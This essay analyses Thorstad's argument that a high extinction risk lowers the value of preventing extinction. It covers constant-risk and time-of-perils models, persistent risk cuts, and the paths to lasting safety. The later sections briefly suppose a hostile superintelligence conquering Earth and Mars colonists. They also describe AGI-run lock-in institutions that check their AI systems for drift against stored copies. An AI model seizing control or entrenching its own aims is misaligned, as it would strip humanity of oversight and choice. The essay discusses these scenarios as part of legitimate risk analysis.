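# Persistent risk reduction as a reply to Thorstad's existential risk pessimism argument

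## Why would a higher risk of extinction make preventing it less valuable?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Philosophers who worry about such risks often start from Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second many times worse, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. Humanity might otherwise last for billions of years, so even a small reduction in the chance of losing that future can look better than any other use of the same money. The *astronomical value thesis* is the general claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, rely heavily on this thesis, since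 preventing extinction is often their first concrete recommendation.

Many people who think preventing extinction is highly valuable also think the risk is high. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. David Thorstad, a philosopher formerly at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, calls this outlook *existential risk pessimism* and uses an illustrative risk of 20% per century.

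In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that pessimism is in tension with the astronomical value thesis, even though a likely danger usually deserves more attention than an unlikely one. *High risk, low reward* (2023), the published successor to that working paper, makes the same case. Thorstad accepts that one should weigh outcomes by their probability, and his argument works even if future lives count as much as present ones. If the risk is high in every century, the future is probably short, and saving a short future is worth less than saving a long one. Defenders of the thesis can reply that some actions lower the risk permanently and so lengthen the future. The model is the easiest way to see what that reply has to overcome.

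A risk estimate of 20% could apply to this century alone or to every century humanity lives to see. Commenters noticed this ambiguity when Thorstad (2022) posted a version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. The basic model depends on the second reading, but the alarming estimates support only the first. Ord's one in six covers only the next hundred years. Ord also gives humanity roughly even odds of never suffering an existential catastrophe, which is incompatible with a one-in-six risk in every century, because at that rate the chance of lasting even fifty centuries is about one in 9,000.

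### The Simple Model

The model goes back to Ord's report *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), which found the value of reducing existential risk to be "large, but not overwhelming" on natural assumptions. Thorstad's working paper credits the model jointly to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, but *High risk, low reward* credits Ord alone. Adamczewski's paper *The expected value of the long-term future*, which appeared under the name Sittler (2018), starts from an unpublished draft of Ord's.

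The Simple Model makes three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r, given that humanity has survived up to it. And every catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. Humanity then survives this century with probability 1−r, this one and the next with probability (1−r)², and so on. Counting a century's value only if humanity gets through it, the expected value of the world is

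v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the world is 4v, the value of four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is 999v. The pessimist's world is worth far less to begin with, even though only the risk of extinction is different.

Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, and can do nothing about later centuries. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. What does humanity gain by surviving it? It gains this century, worth v, plus the expected value of everything after, v(1−r)/r, and these add up to v/r. Multiply the two:

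fr × v/r = fv.

The gain, fv, does not depend on r. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one percentage point, but survival is then worth 50v, so the gain is the same. The gain also cannot exceed v, because f cannot exceed 1. An action that removed a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and *High risk, low reward* points out that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

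Pessimism makes no difference to the value of a relative cut in one century's risk, but it lowers the value of an absolute cut, meaning a cut by the same number of percentage points whatever the starting risk. Comparing absolute cuts may be fairer, since taking a 20% risk down to 10% is surely harder than taking 2% down to 1%. If f now stands for the number of points removed, the gain is fv/r, which still can't exceed v because nobody can remove more risk than there is. Removing a tenth of a percentage point from a 20% risk is worth 0.005v, while removing the same amount from a 0.2% risk is worth 0.5v, a hundred times as much.

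Whether it is more realistic to measure risk reduction in percentage points or in fractions depends on how hard risk is to remove. Ord, as Sittler reports, thinks percentage points get harder to eliminate when few remain, which favours fractions. When risk is high there is not much future to save, when it is low there is not much risk to remove, and "there is no sweet spot between these extremes." Ord adds that half a century of extra civilisation is roughly in proportion to the sacrifice, since halving the risk might require giving up new technologies or living under much stronger surveillance. The cancellation depends on this guess about effort, though. If a given sum of money removed a larger *fraction* of a big risk than of a small one, perhaps because a neglected danger still had cheap remedies, pessimism would strengthen the case for prevention even in the Simple Model. Thorstad's algebra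 holds the fraction f fixed, so it does not cover this case.

Sittler, again following Ord, attributes the intuition that higher risk makes prevention more valuable to a cruder model that people often use informally. This model multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential, A, by one minus the total risk of failing to get there, R. If A is immense, so is the value of any reduction in R. But R covers all the risk humanity will ever face, and it is easy to mistake this century's risk for the total. If the risk is 20% in every century, this century's risk is much smaller than R.

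### What if the future gets better?

The assumption of constant value is the easiest to attack, because later centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives. Thorstad first lets value grow linearly, so that the Nth century is worth N times the present one, and then lets it grow with the square of N. A relative cut of f in this century's risk is worth fv/r in the linear case and fv(2−r)/r² in the quadratic one. The figures for a 10% cut are as follows.

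| Value per century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |

Growth makes reducing risk more valuable on both views, but much more so for the optimist, because the best centuries come late and the pessimist doubts that humanity will see them. In the blog post *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad notes that with linear growth and 20% risk, even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only five times the present century.

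Faster growth makes reducing risk more valuable. An appendix to *High risk, low reward* considers cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at a steady speed, and finds that the same 10% cut at 20% risk is worth 60.5v. With exponential growth, the expected value of the future can be infinite. If value grows by 25% a century, growth exactly offsets a 20% risk, so each future century is worth as much in expectation as the one before it, and the sum has no limit. That rate is not extreme, given that world population more than tripled over the last century, but it would have to continue forever. *High risk, low reward* calculates that growth of 2.1% a year would push income per head past 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries, and Sittler observes that known physics permits cubic growth at best in the long run.

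A sudden jump in value is harder to dismiss. One commenter on the Forum thought value might shoot up once civilisation captures a large share of the sun's energy, then level off at perhaps a billion times today's level or more. If the jump came as early as next century, the same 10% cut at 20% risk would be worth about 80 million v, which most people would call astronomical. If it came fifty centuries from now, the cut would be worth about 1,400v. So a pessimist can defend the thesis through growth alone, provided the growth is enormous and comes soon, a case Thorstad's table does not cover.

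### The time of perils

The way out that Thorstad takes most seriously drops constant risk instead. On the *time of perils hypothesis*, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity's technology has for the moment outrun its wisdom. Risk is high now, but if humanity survives the dangerous period it will fall to a low level and stay there. Let the dangerous period last N centuries at risk r, and let q be the per-century risk that remains afterwards, the post-peril risk. The value of a relative cut of f in this century's risk is then

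fv[1−(1−r)^N] + f·r(1−r)^(N−1) × v(1−q)/q.

The first term covers value within the dangerous period and can never exceed v, so any value beyond that must come from the second. The second term's factors, from left to right, follow the order of events. The action adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity must then survive the other N−1 dangerous centuries, which it does with probability (1−r)^(N−1). If it succeeds, it reaches a safe future worth v(1−q)/q, which is the Simple Model's formula with a much smaller risk.

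For the value of reducing risk to be astronomical, the dangerous period must be short and the post-peril risk very low. With two dangerous centuries at 20% risk and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut in risk is worth 160v. (The text of *High risk, low reward* attaches this figure to a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but its table and formula both give 0.01%.) If the post-peril risk is 1% instead, the value drops to 1.6v. If it stays at 0.01% but the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value is only 0.1v, no better than in the Simple Model. In the paper's analogy, someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a whole year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

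Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so fast, and the reasons for expecting it to are a separate matter. But a commenter on the Forum pointed out that, in Thorstad's own formula, pessimism doesn't always weaken the case for prevention. The main term depends on r through r(1−r)^(N−1), where r is the risk per century during the dangerous period and N is the number of dangerous centuries. A higher r means that a given relative cut removes more risk this century, but also that humanity is less likely to survive the remaining dangerous centuries. The first effect is larger as long as r is below 1/N. With Ord's one in six, that holds for any dangerous period shorter than six centuries. If there are two dangerous centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 20v if r is 2% and 160v if r is 20%, so it is worth about eight times as much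 on the more pessimistic estimate.

The objection is correct, and it applies in exactly the cases where the astronomical value thesis is most likely to be true. But it depends on measuring cuts as fractions of the risk. If a cut is a fixed number of percentage points, the main term varies only with (1−r)^(N−1), which never rises with r. Still, higher risk does not always make prevention less valuable. It does when risk stays high for a long time, so this doesn't count against the view of someone who is pessimistic about the next two centuries but optimistic about the rest.

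The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) have since described a similar paradox in *The Paradox of Doom*, which examines how extinction risk affects people's patience. Parents can hedge against their own deaths by having children who outlive them, but no one can hedge against the death of everybody, so extinction risk directly raises the rate at which a society discounts the future. A society that comes to believe the risk is higher therefore grows more impatient and invests less in avoiding it. This claim concerns the incentive to reduce risk, whereas Thorstad's concerns the value of doing so. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for cases where people believe that a particular measure will lower the underlying risk.

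### The assumption under attack

In every model above, Thorstad assumes that an action changes the chance of surviving the present century but not the risk in any later century. This is why the gain in the Simple Model can never exceed v. Even if someone eliminated this century's risk entirely, humanity would still face a 20% risk in the next. Thorstad grants that the assumption may seem implausible, since an institution that reduces risk now might keep doing so for several centuries. Anyone who thinks a permanent reduction is possible can therefore accept the algebra but deny that it measures the value of the best actions.

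## How much more is a lasting cut in risk worth?

In the 2022 working paper, Thorstad considers "global risk reduction", which lowers the risk of extinction in this century and every later one. He argues that even a permanent cut may be worth little to a pessimist. *High risk, low reward* gives the same argument and figures.

The calculation compares two futures. In the Simple Model, a future with per-century risk r is worth v(1−r)/r, which equals v/r − v. If an action removes a fraction f of the risk in every century, the new risk is (1−f)r and the future is worth v/[(1−f)r] − v. Subtracting the old value from the new one gives

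v/[(1−f)r] − v/r = [f/(1−f)] × v/r.

At 20% risk per century, v/r is 5v. A permanent 10% cut, from 20% to 18%, raises this to about 5.56v, so the cut is worth about 0.56v. The same cut for one century is worth 0.1v, so making it permanent multiplies its value by less than six. A permanent 90% cut, from 20% to 2%, is worth 45v.

The multiplier is so small because the expected future is still short after the cut. Dividing the permanent value by the one-century value, fv, gives a multiplier of 1/[(1−f)r], which is the average number of centuries until extinction at the new risk. The multiplier is about 5.6 if the new risk is 18% per century and 1,000 if it is 0.1%.

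The value of a permanent cut has no upper limit, however. As f approaches 1, the remaining risk approaches zero and the expected length of the future grows without limit. Starting from 20% risk, a 99% cut is worth 495v and a 99.9% cut is worth 4,995v, so going from 99% to 99.9% adds far more value than the first 99% does. Eliminating all risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposed action that could do this.

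Eliminating the risk for a limited time adds much less value. If the risk is zero for N centuries and then returns to its old level, humanity is certain to survive those N centuries and then has the same prospects as it has today. The gain is exactly Nv, the value of the N safe centuries themselves.

### Effects that wear off

Thorstad gives no formula for a partial cut that lasts for some number of centuries, but one follows from the Simple Model. Let the cut last P centuries, after which the risk goes back to r. Until then, everything happens just as it would under a permanent cut. The two cases differ only if humanity is still alive when the effect ends, which has probability [1−(1−f)r]^P. Humanity then loses whatever a permanent cut would have been worth from that point on. Because prospects in the Simple Model look the same from every century, that loss equals the full value of a permanent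 cut today. Subtracting the loss, weighted by its probability, gives the value of the temporary cut:

(1 − [1−(1−f)r]^P) × [f/(1−f)] × v/r.

For a 10% cut in a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 0.10v if the effect lasts one century, 0.35v for five, 0.48v for ten and 0.55v for twenty. Extending the effect from twenty centuries to eternity adds only about 0.01v, because at 18% risk per century humanity has a 2% chance of lasting twenty centuries.

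Persistence matters more when the cut is deep, because humanity is then likely to survive long enough to benefit. The same formula gives these values for cuts from a starting risk of 20%.

| New risk per century | 1 century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.10v | 0.48v | 0.56v | 0.56v | 0.56v |
| 2% | 0.90v | 8.2v | 39v | 45v | 45v |
| 0.1% | 1.0v | 9.9v | 95v | 629v | 995v |

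Over ten centuries, cutting the risk to 0.1% is worth only slightly more than cutting it to 2%. The difference becomes large only over hundreds of centuries. So if every century has the same value, a defender of the astronomical value thesis needs a cut that is nearly complete and extremely durable.

### Does pessimism still lower the value?

Thorstad notes that the value of a permanent cut falls as the starting risk rises, which is correct as long as f, the fraction by which risk is cut, stays fixed. For example, a permanent 10% cut is worth 56v at a starting risk of 0.2%, 5.6v at 2% and 0.56v at 20%.

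But some lasting changes might be better described by the level of risk they leave behind. Imagine a system of international controls that would hold the risk at 0.1% per century however dangerous the world was before. If r′ is the final risk, the gain is

v(1/r′ − 1/r),

which rises with the starting risk r. Going from 20% to 0.1% is worth 995v, from 2% to 0.1% it is worth 950v, and from 0.2% to 0.1% only 500v. The safe future is the same in each case, and the pessimist gives up less to get it.

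This helps the pessimist only a little. Raising the starting risk from 2% to 20% increases the gain from a permanent cut to 0.1% by only about 5%, and it requires removing 99.5% of the risk instead of 95%. If the higher starting risk made success even a twentieth less likely, the advantage would disappear. Still, Thorstad's inverse relationship between risk and value doesn't hold for every kind of permanent reduction. If an action would make the world very safe, the starting risk barely affects the value of success.

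Most actual proposals target one danger, so the other dangers limit what they can achieve. Suppose engineered pandemics made up half of a 20% risk per century and someone eliminated them forever. The remaining risk would be 10% per century, and the gain would be 10v − 5v = 5v. If the other dangers came to only 1% per century, eliminating the same ten-point hazard would be worth about 91v. The value of removing a danger therefore depends heavily on whether anyone deals with the rest. If people later cut the remaining 10% to 1%, they would add another 90v, but the same cut would add far less if the first hazard were still there.

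Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this point to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion on biosecurity to remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe. They assumed that ten billion people would be alive throughout the next million years if nothing went wrong. If biological risk is 2% per century, the top of their range, the spending buys a year of human life for about 12.5 cents. When Thorstad adds other dangers, bringing the total risk to 20% per century, the cost per year of life rises to $50 if the cut in biological risk is permanent and $250 if it lasts only one century.

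Permanence multiplies the value of the spending by five here, as the Simple Model predicts. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life, which falls between the two figures, so the spending meets the benchmark only if its effects are permanent. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower estimates of biological risk, however, the spending misses the benchmark at 20% total risk even if its effects are permanent. If the total risk were 1%, permanence would multiply the value by about 100.

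### When persistence and growth combine

Thorstad tests permanent reductions and growing value separately, and finds that neither is enough to support the thesis for a pessimist. A permanent reduction is worth much more when value also grows. Under quadratic growth, where the Nth century is worth N² times the present one, the future is worth 180v at a constant risk of 20%, about 256v at 18% and about 242,550v at 2%. A permanent cut from 20% to 18% is therefore worth about 76v, and one from 20% to 2% about 242,000v. The following values come from Thorstad's formulas, with a starting risk of 20%.

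| Value per century | 10% cut, one century | 10% cut, permanent | 90% cut, one century | 90% cut, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.56v | 0.9v | 45v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5.3v | 4.5v | 2,430v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 76v | 40.5v | 242,000v |

Under quadratic growth, the total value of a future rises roughly with the cube of its length. The permanent 90% cut makes the average time to extinction ten times longer, from five centuries to fifty, which multiplies the value of the future by more than a thousand. A cut that lasts one century only makes humanity more likely to survive that century, after which its expected future is as short as before.

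A pessimist can consistently think that humanity is in great danger and that a particular reform would end most of it. Thorstad could object that a world with a 2% risk in every century is no longer the pessimist's world, but the pessimist believes that risk will stay high *unless someone acts*. The size of the cut is a harder problem for the pessimist. A permanent cut of one ten-thousandth of the risk, again starting from 20% and with quadratic growth, is worth only about 0.06v.

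### A model measured in years

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, also uses a cut of a ten-thousandth, or one basis point, as a realistic example. The report's model uses years instead of centuries, so an action's effect can last much less than a century. The user sets a risk and a value for every year, lowers the risk by a chosen fraction for a chosen number of years, and compares the expected value of the future before and after. The unit is the value of one year at today's level.

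The code accompanying Muñoz Morán (2023) sets the constant risk at about 0.223% a year, or 20% per century. In the time of perils version, that risk lasts for a hundred years and then falls to 0.01% a year, or about 1% per century. The basis point is a share of the existing risk, so the action lowers a yearly risk of 0.2229% to about 0.22288%. The gains below assume constant value and are expressed in days of today's world.

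| How long the cut lasts | Constant risk | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 days | 0.6 days |
| 5 years | 0.2 days | 3.2 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days |

The action could still be a good use of money despite these small numbers, because a day of life for the whole of humanity is a great deal. The numbers also show that the returns to persistence diminish. Under constant risk, each of the first fifty years of persistence adds about ten times as much value as each year between 500 and 2,000. Muñoz Morán explains that later years count for less because humanity is less likely to reach them. An effect that lasts 2,000 years has about 99% of the value of a permanent one.

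In the time of perils the drop is steeper, about twenty-five to one, and most of it has a different cause. Little risk remains after the first century, so cutting it by a ten-thousandth achieves almost nothing. Persistence is also less necessary, because people who survive the dangerous century reach a safer future even if the original action no longer has any effect. A cut that lasts fifty years is worth 32 days in the time of perils, about twice what a permanent cut is worth under constant risk.

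Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the project, concludes that great value requires relatively high persistence. This fits the project's constant-risk results better than its other results. If value grows with the cube of time and the time of perils hypothesis is true, cutting risk by one basis point for a single year is worth about 10,900 years of today's world. With the same growth but constant risk, the same cut is worth only 98 years even if it lasts 2,000 years. Muñoz Morán doubts that large effects often last beyond fifty years, and on that view the future path of risk and value matters much more than persistence does.

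Muñoz Morán finds in simulations that permanently halving a constant risk adds about as much value as the entire future had before. This suggests that the permanent cuts Thorstad considers fall short of astronomical value only because the pessimist's future was worth so little to begin with.

### Small changes in a very large risk

Some of the largest estimates in this debate seem to need only a tiny reduction in risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes about 10^16 future lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8). Thorstad points out that this calculation works only if the risk is cumulative, meaning the chance of extinction at any time in those billion years.

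A billion years is ten million centuries. At 20% risk per century, the chance of lasting that long is so close to zero that its decimal expansion would begin with more than 900,000 zeros. To raise it by a millionth of a percentage point, one must raise it to at least that level, which requires

(1−r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10^−8.

Solving for r gives a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad's paper gives 1.6 in a million, but solving its equation gives 1.8.) A tiny-looking change in cumulative risk therefore requires per-century risk to fall to about a hundred-thousandth of the pessimist's 20%.

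Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim misleading rather than false, which seems right. The required figure is an average over ten million centuries, so a few centuries at 20% would hardly affect it. One action also does not have to produce all the later safety, because other people or other causes might produce some or all of it. But the safety has to come from somewhere, and removing every danger that humans create would not be enough. *High risk, low reward* cites Ord's estimate that natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carry a risk of about one in ten thousand per century, and this natural risk alone is more than fifty times the required figure.

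## Could anything done now keep risk low for thousands of centuries?

People who expect a long, safe future often conflate three claims. The first, the time of perils hypothesis, is that risk will fall anyway if humanity survives the next few centuries. If that is true, an action today only has to help humanity survive those centuries. The second is that an action today can itself lower the risk in every later century, which is the permanent reduction that Thorstad models. The third is that an action today can make civilisation more likely to settle into a stable, safe state. The action's own effects could then fade within decades, because the state would maintain itself.

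Thorstad doesn't model that last possibility separately, but we can estimate its value with the Simple Model. If the stable state carries a risk of one in a million per century, the future in it is worth about a million v. Raising the chance of reaching it soon by one in 10,000 is therefore worth about 100v, whereas permanently cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.56v. This depends on the state lasting, because if it broke down after a million years and the risk went back to 20%, the same increase would be worth only about 1v.

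Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. For example, if civilisation were certain to become safe, nobody could make that outcome more likely, and only surviving until then would matter.

### Institutions, and what would have happened anyway

According to *High risk, low reward*, institutions founded today, or their successors, would have to last for millions of years to rescue the astronomical value thesis. Thorstad finds this hard to believe, and human civilisation is only about 6,000 years old.

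Muñoz Morán gives several reasons for doubting that large effects often last beyond fifty years. Political change can undo a safeguard, and technological change can make it irrelevant. Someone else might also have introduced the same safeguard soon afterwards. If a government bans a dangerous kind of research today, and another government would have banned it in thirty years anyway, the first government makes a difference for only thirty years, even if the ban lasts forever.

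The last reason, that others might later make the same cut anyway, weakens the case less than it seems to. Suppose someone permanently cuts the risk from 20% to 2% per century, and others would have done the same a century later. Acting early raises the chance of surviving this century by 18 percentage points, and survival is worth 50v, where v is the value of one century, so the gain is 9v. This is a fifth of what the cut would be worth if nobody else ever made it, but ten times what it would be worth if the risk returned to 20% after a century. Political reversals and new dangers are a more serious problem, because they threaten the later efforts as well.

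### Wisdom and wealth

Risk might also fall without any permanent intervention if humanity grows wiser. Sagan and Ord both blame the danger on a lack of wisdom. Thorstad objects that neither explains what wisdom consists of, why it should increase so much, or how it would reduce risk so far. Risk would have to fall by a factor of 2,000 to get from 20% to 0.01% per century.

Ord suggests that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individual people do not change. Thorstad examines both. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, whereas a nation cares mainly about its own. But Thorstad says that many nations have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them would make extinction at most twenty times as important to the people in charge. Only China and India are that large, but the United States, at about 4%, is close enough for the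 argument. As for patience, some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

The factor of twenty measures how much weight a government would give to safety, not how much risk it would remove. Nations also create some of the danger by competing, and a united humanity would have less reason to build weapons. One commenter on the Forum added that engineers routinely reduce the failure rates of aircraft and rockets by very large factors. But engineers learn from crashes, and no one would be left to do that after an extinction. These replies show that a 2,000-fold fall in risk is conceivable, but Thorstad is right that nobody has explained how wisdom would produce it.

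Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model does offer a mechanism, and Thorstad considers it among the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis. Society divides its workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. Each sector's output depends on its number of workers and its level of technology. The risk at time t is then

δₜ = δ̄ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β),

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and δ̄, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are equal, risk depends only on the ratio of consumption to safety. When both equal 1, for example, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves the risk.

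As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so it becomes rational to move workers into safety work. Aschenbrenner proves that risk can then rise at first and later fall towards zero, much as some economists think pollution rises and then falls as countries become rich. This happens only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough and consumption doesn't raise risk much faster than safety work lowers it.

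How fast risk falls also matters, because humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. If a 20% risk halves every century, that chance is about 65%. If the risk instead falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its original level in successive centuries, and so on, it still approaches zero, but too slowly for the total to be finite, so extinction is eventually certain.

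Thorstad's main objection is that Aschenbrenner's model ties existential risk to consumption. Consumption drives climate change, but pessimists worry most about engineered pandemics and AI, which come from advancing technology. Moving workers out of consumer goods lowers the risk in Aschenbrenner's equation, but it would not undo a dangerous discovery. Replacing consumption with technology in the equation would not easily fix this, because technology affects both sectors and the proofs might no longer hold.

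Safety research can also create risks. Ord and others, for example, oppose developing technology to deflect asteroids, because people might use it for mining or war and send an asteroid towards Earth. It is hard to judge the size of this problem from the asteroid case, because asteroids account for very little of the risk that pessimists estimate. Better detection of new diseases has no such obvious drawback.

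The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. Each country benefits from protection that others pay for, so each has a reason to pay too little, and politicians facing election have little reason to think about distant generations. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that actual spending may fall short. This weakens the claim that risk will fall anyway, but it also means that reforms today could improve the odds of reaching the safe part of the curve by making governments spend more sensibly.

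### Space settlement

Settling other planets could make extinction much less likely if disasters on different planets were independent. If each of six planets had a 20% risk per century, the chance of losing all six in the same century would be about 0.006%. But if some disaster with a 1% chance per century could reach every settlement, total risk would be at least 1% per century, however many planets people settled.

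It is reasonable to assume that asteroids and supervolcanoes would threaten each planet independently, but Thorstad points out that no one is a pessimist because of these risks. Ord considers natural risk tiny, and puts the risk from climate change, which a second planet might also help with, at only one in a thousand over the next hundred years. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth would have little difficulty defeating a few colonists on Mars, and people capable of killing everyone on Earth with a pathogen could perhaps deliver it to Mars as well. Settlements light years apart would be safer, since a catastrophe would take years to travel between them, but Thorstad expects that it will take many millennia to establish them.

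Commenters on the Forum thought this underestimated the protection Mars would offer, because a colony there would have airlocks and constant monitoring, and deaths on Earth might give it advance warning. It would be better protected against an accidental laboratory leak than against a deliberate attack. One commenter thought the number of colonies might double every century, which would give about a million after twenty centuries. Thorstad doubted this because the nearest star system is more than four light years away and each new colony needs people and supplies.

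Another commenter worried that settlement could increase the danger, since weapons might cross distances over which trust cannot develop. The effect on risk depends largely on whether a star system is easier to defend than to attack, which nobody knows. Space settlement therefore gives some support to the claim that risk will fall anyway, but without AI it probably comes too late to help a pessimist.

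### Advanced AI

Many of Thorstad's opponents think the strongest argument for lasting safety is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity that could manage all the major risks. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside. Thorstad explains in a footnote that the questions it raises are too difficult to address in one paper.

The researcher Carl Shulman put the argument to Thorstad on the Forum, as part of a list of reasons to expect the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries. Much of the list describes a society that is harder to destroy:

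- Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop engineered diseases.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war can survive the darkened skies that follow.
- Local production lets industry regrow after a disruption.
- Space settlements survive disasters on Earth.

If growth brings these protections without any special effort, they support the claim that risk will fall anyway. Shulman also argues that AI systems with good aims could block threats from AI systems with bad ones, and could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable situation.

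Extinction is a stable situation too, so bouncing between unstable ones doesn't guarantee that humanity ends up safe. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction each century and, each time it survives, has a 5% chance of becoming permanently safe. Its chance of ever becoming safe is then about 17%. Raising the 5% to 10% would increase that chance to about 29%. Shulman's argument may therefore be a better reason to work toward a safe state than to expect one.

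### How AI could make a policy last

Shulman develops the idea with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

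The institution would first need a lasting record of its purpose. Written constitutions leave later readers to guess what the drafters would have thought about new problems, but an institution could store an artificial mind that understood the original intention and consult it in hard cases. Computers can correct random errors by comparing copies, and copies kept in many places would survive any local disaster.

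The institution would also have to keep acting on that purpose. Human officials have their own ambitions and eventually die, but AI systems could replace them. The institution could test those systems in simulations and restart an old copy to check whether the current ones had drifted. Finally, it would have to fend off rivals. If most of the world's military and economic powers set it up together, its loyal AI systems could outnumber any opposition and watch for attempts to build dangerous weapons.

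In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that two rival countries could achieve something similar without a world government. They could bind themselves to a treaty by giving all their military and police AI the aim of enforcing it. Each side would need to verify the real aims of the other's systems, which requires a much better understanding of how AI works inside.

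These proposals address Muñoz Morán's reasons for expecting effects to fade. An AI-run institution could prevent political reversals. MacAskill adds that technological upheaval would end once civilisation had made nearly every possible discovery. If the first arrangement to take hold shuts out all others, it also matters less that someone else might otherwise soon have done the same.

The institution could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Seventeen such periods, each twice as long as the last, would cover more than a million years. If each had a 95% chance of success, the chance of getting through all seventeen would be about 42%. An institution that had to renew itself every ten years would need 100,000 successes in a row to last a million years, which at the same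 odds would be practically impossible.

Whether any of this reduces existential risk depends on what the institution preserves. A permanent tyranny could be extremely stable and would count as an existential catastrophe. *AGI and Lock-in* mainly covers what would be feasible and says much less about how likely people are to choose it. It therefore supports the claim that action today could improve the odds of a safe state, provided the action also makes that state a good one.

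### Is the danger from AI a one-off?

A commenter on the Forum gave another reason to expect AI risk to fall. At some point people will create an AI more capable than themselves. If it doesn't destroy them, a second AI will find it much harder to do so, because it will face an established rival at least as capable. Humanity would then go through this transition only once, but it faces the danger of nuclear war or engineered disease in every century.

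This seems plausible for the first arrival of superintelligence, though it assumes that the first AI stays both powerful and friendly. Surviving that transition would also remove only one danger. Ord puts the risk from AI at about 10% over the next hundred years, and Thorstad counts 8.6% from other human-made dangers in Ord's estimates. If AI risk vanished after this century but the 8.6% risk recurred every century, the future after the transition would be worth only about 11v. To keep risk low for thousands of centuries, AI would have to reduce the other risks as well.

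Thorstad doubts that AI would have the power to remove nearly all risk. In a 2025 podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he argued that anyone who expects this is relying on the singularity hypothesis, even if they deny it. This hypothesis holds that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

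Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers the hypothesis an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. Good ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace grew about eighteenfold. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If a tenth of an algorithm's work can't be sped up, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Energy supplies and the size of atoms set physical limits. In chess, weather forecasting and several other areas, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in performance.

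Thorstad does not deny that AI can improve very quickly for a time, but he disputes whether such growth can continue through many orders of magnitude, so a few years of rapid progress would not settle the question. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophers' criticisms, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could plausibly quickly change what AI can do.

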